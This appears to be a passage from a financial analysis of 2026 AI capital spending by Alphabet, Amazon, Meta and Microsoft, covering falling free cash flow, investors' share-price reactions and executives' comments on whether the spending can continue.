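Free cash flow is the money a company has left from its operations after paying for capex. It is a good test of whether a company can sustain "higher capex for longer", because a company with negative free cash flow has to borrow, sell shares or use its savings to keep investing at that level.

The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Most of the fall came after June, when the figure was still $150.6 billion. If their capital spending grew 40% in 2027, it would rise by about $290 billion, nearly five times their free cash flow. To cover that, the companies would need far more cash from their operations or would have to raise money elsewhere.

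Alphabet's free cash flow fell from $10.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to −$5.9 billion in the second and −$9.1 billion in the third. Capital spending was only part of the cause in the third quarter, because Alphabet also paid a European Commission fine and built up stocks of AI chips to sell. But Morningstar's *Alphabet earnings* forecast that free cash flow would stay negative in the coming quarters. Amazon and Meta also had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Microsoft's was positive, at $19.6 billion in the quarter to June, and the company expected it to remain so through its 2027 fiscal year.

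Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, still said that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and told analysts, "We can fund this plan." He admitted that it would be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years. Jassy's case for several more years of heavy investment therefore depends on customers' demand for computing. Munster's case also depended on that demand in February, before he added the pledge to his argument.

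### How investors reacted

Investors didn't consistently punish companies for spending more.

| Month | Company | News on capex | Other news | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Alphabet | Plan raised by $5 billion | Cloud revenue up 63% | Up about 7% |
| April | Meta | Plan raised by $10 billion | No firm dates for new AI models | Down 6% |
| July | Alphabet | Plan raised by $15 billion | Cloud revenue up 82%; free cash flow negative | Down more than 7% |
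| July | Microsoft | Plan unchanged apart from leases | Revenue from Azure, its cloud service, up 43% | Up 9% |
| October | Microsoft | Plan cut by $5 billion | Azure revenue up 48% | Up about 2.5% |

Alphabet's cloud business grew even faster in the second quarter than in the first (S&P Global, 2026), but the company's shares fell. Alphabet had raised its spending plan by three times as much as in the first quarter and no longer had cash left over. Jander (2026) wrote in *Google Raises Capex, Wall Street Sells* that investors weren't sure the company could pay for its goals. Meta's shares also fell in October, after it announced that its free cash flow had turned negative.

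Microsoft's 9% gain suggests that investors preferred restrained capital spending. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026) also credits "steady capex spending". Earnings reports contain a lot of news, so capex may have had little to do with some of these share price movements. But if shareholders keep rewarding restraint, companies with negative free cash flow will find it harder to increase spending in 2028 and 2029.

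The companies could also cut this spending fairly quickly. Asked in July what Microsoft would do if the industry built too much, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said most of its capital spending now went to processors, which it could order at relatively short notice. If demand fell, she said, Microsoft could "just slow down" those purchases and delay construction.

Hood's answer weakens the case for "higher capex for longer", because a company that mostly buys processors can order fewer the next quarter, while one halfway through building a power plant has a strong reason to finish it. Long-term purchase commitments limit how far companies can cut orders, especially at Alphabet. Even so, the companies' spending would be harder to stop if they were moving money from processors to power.
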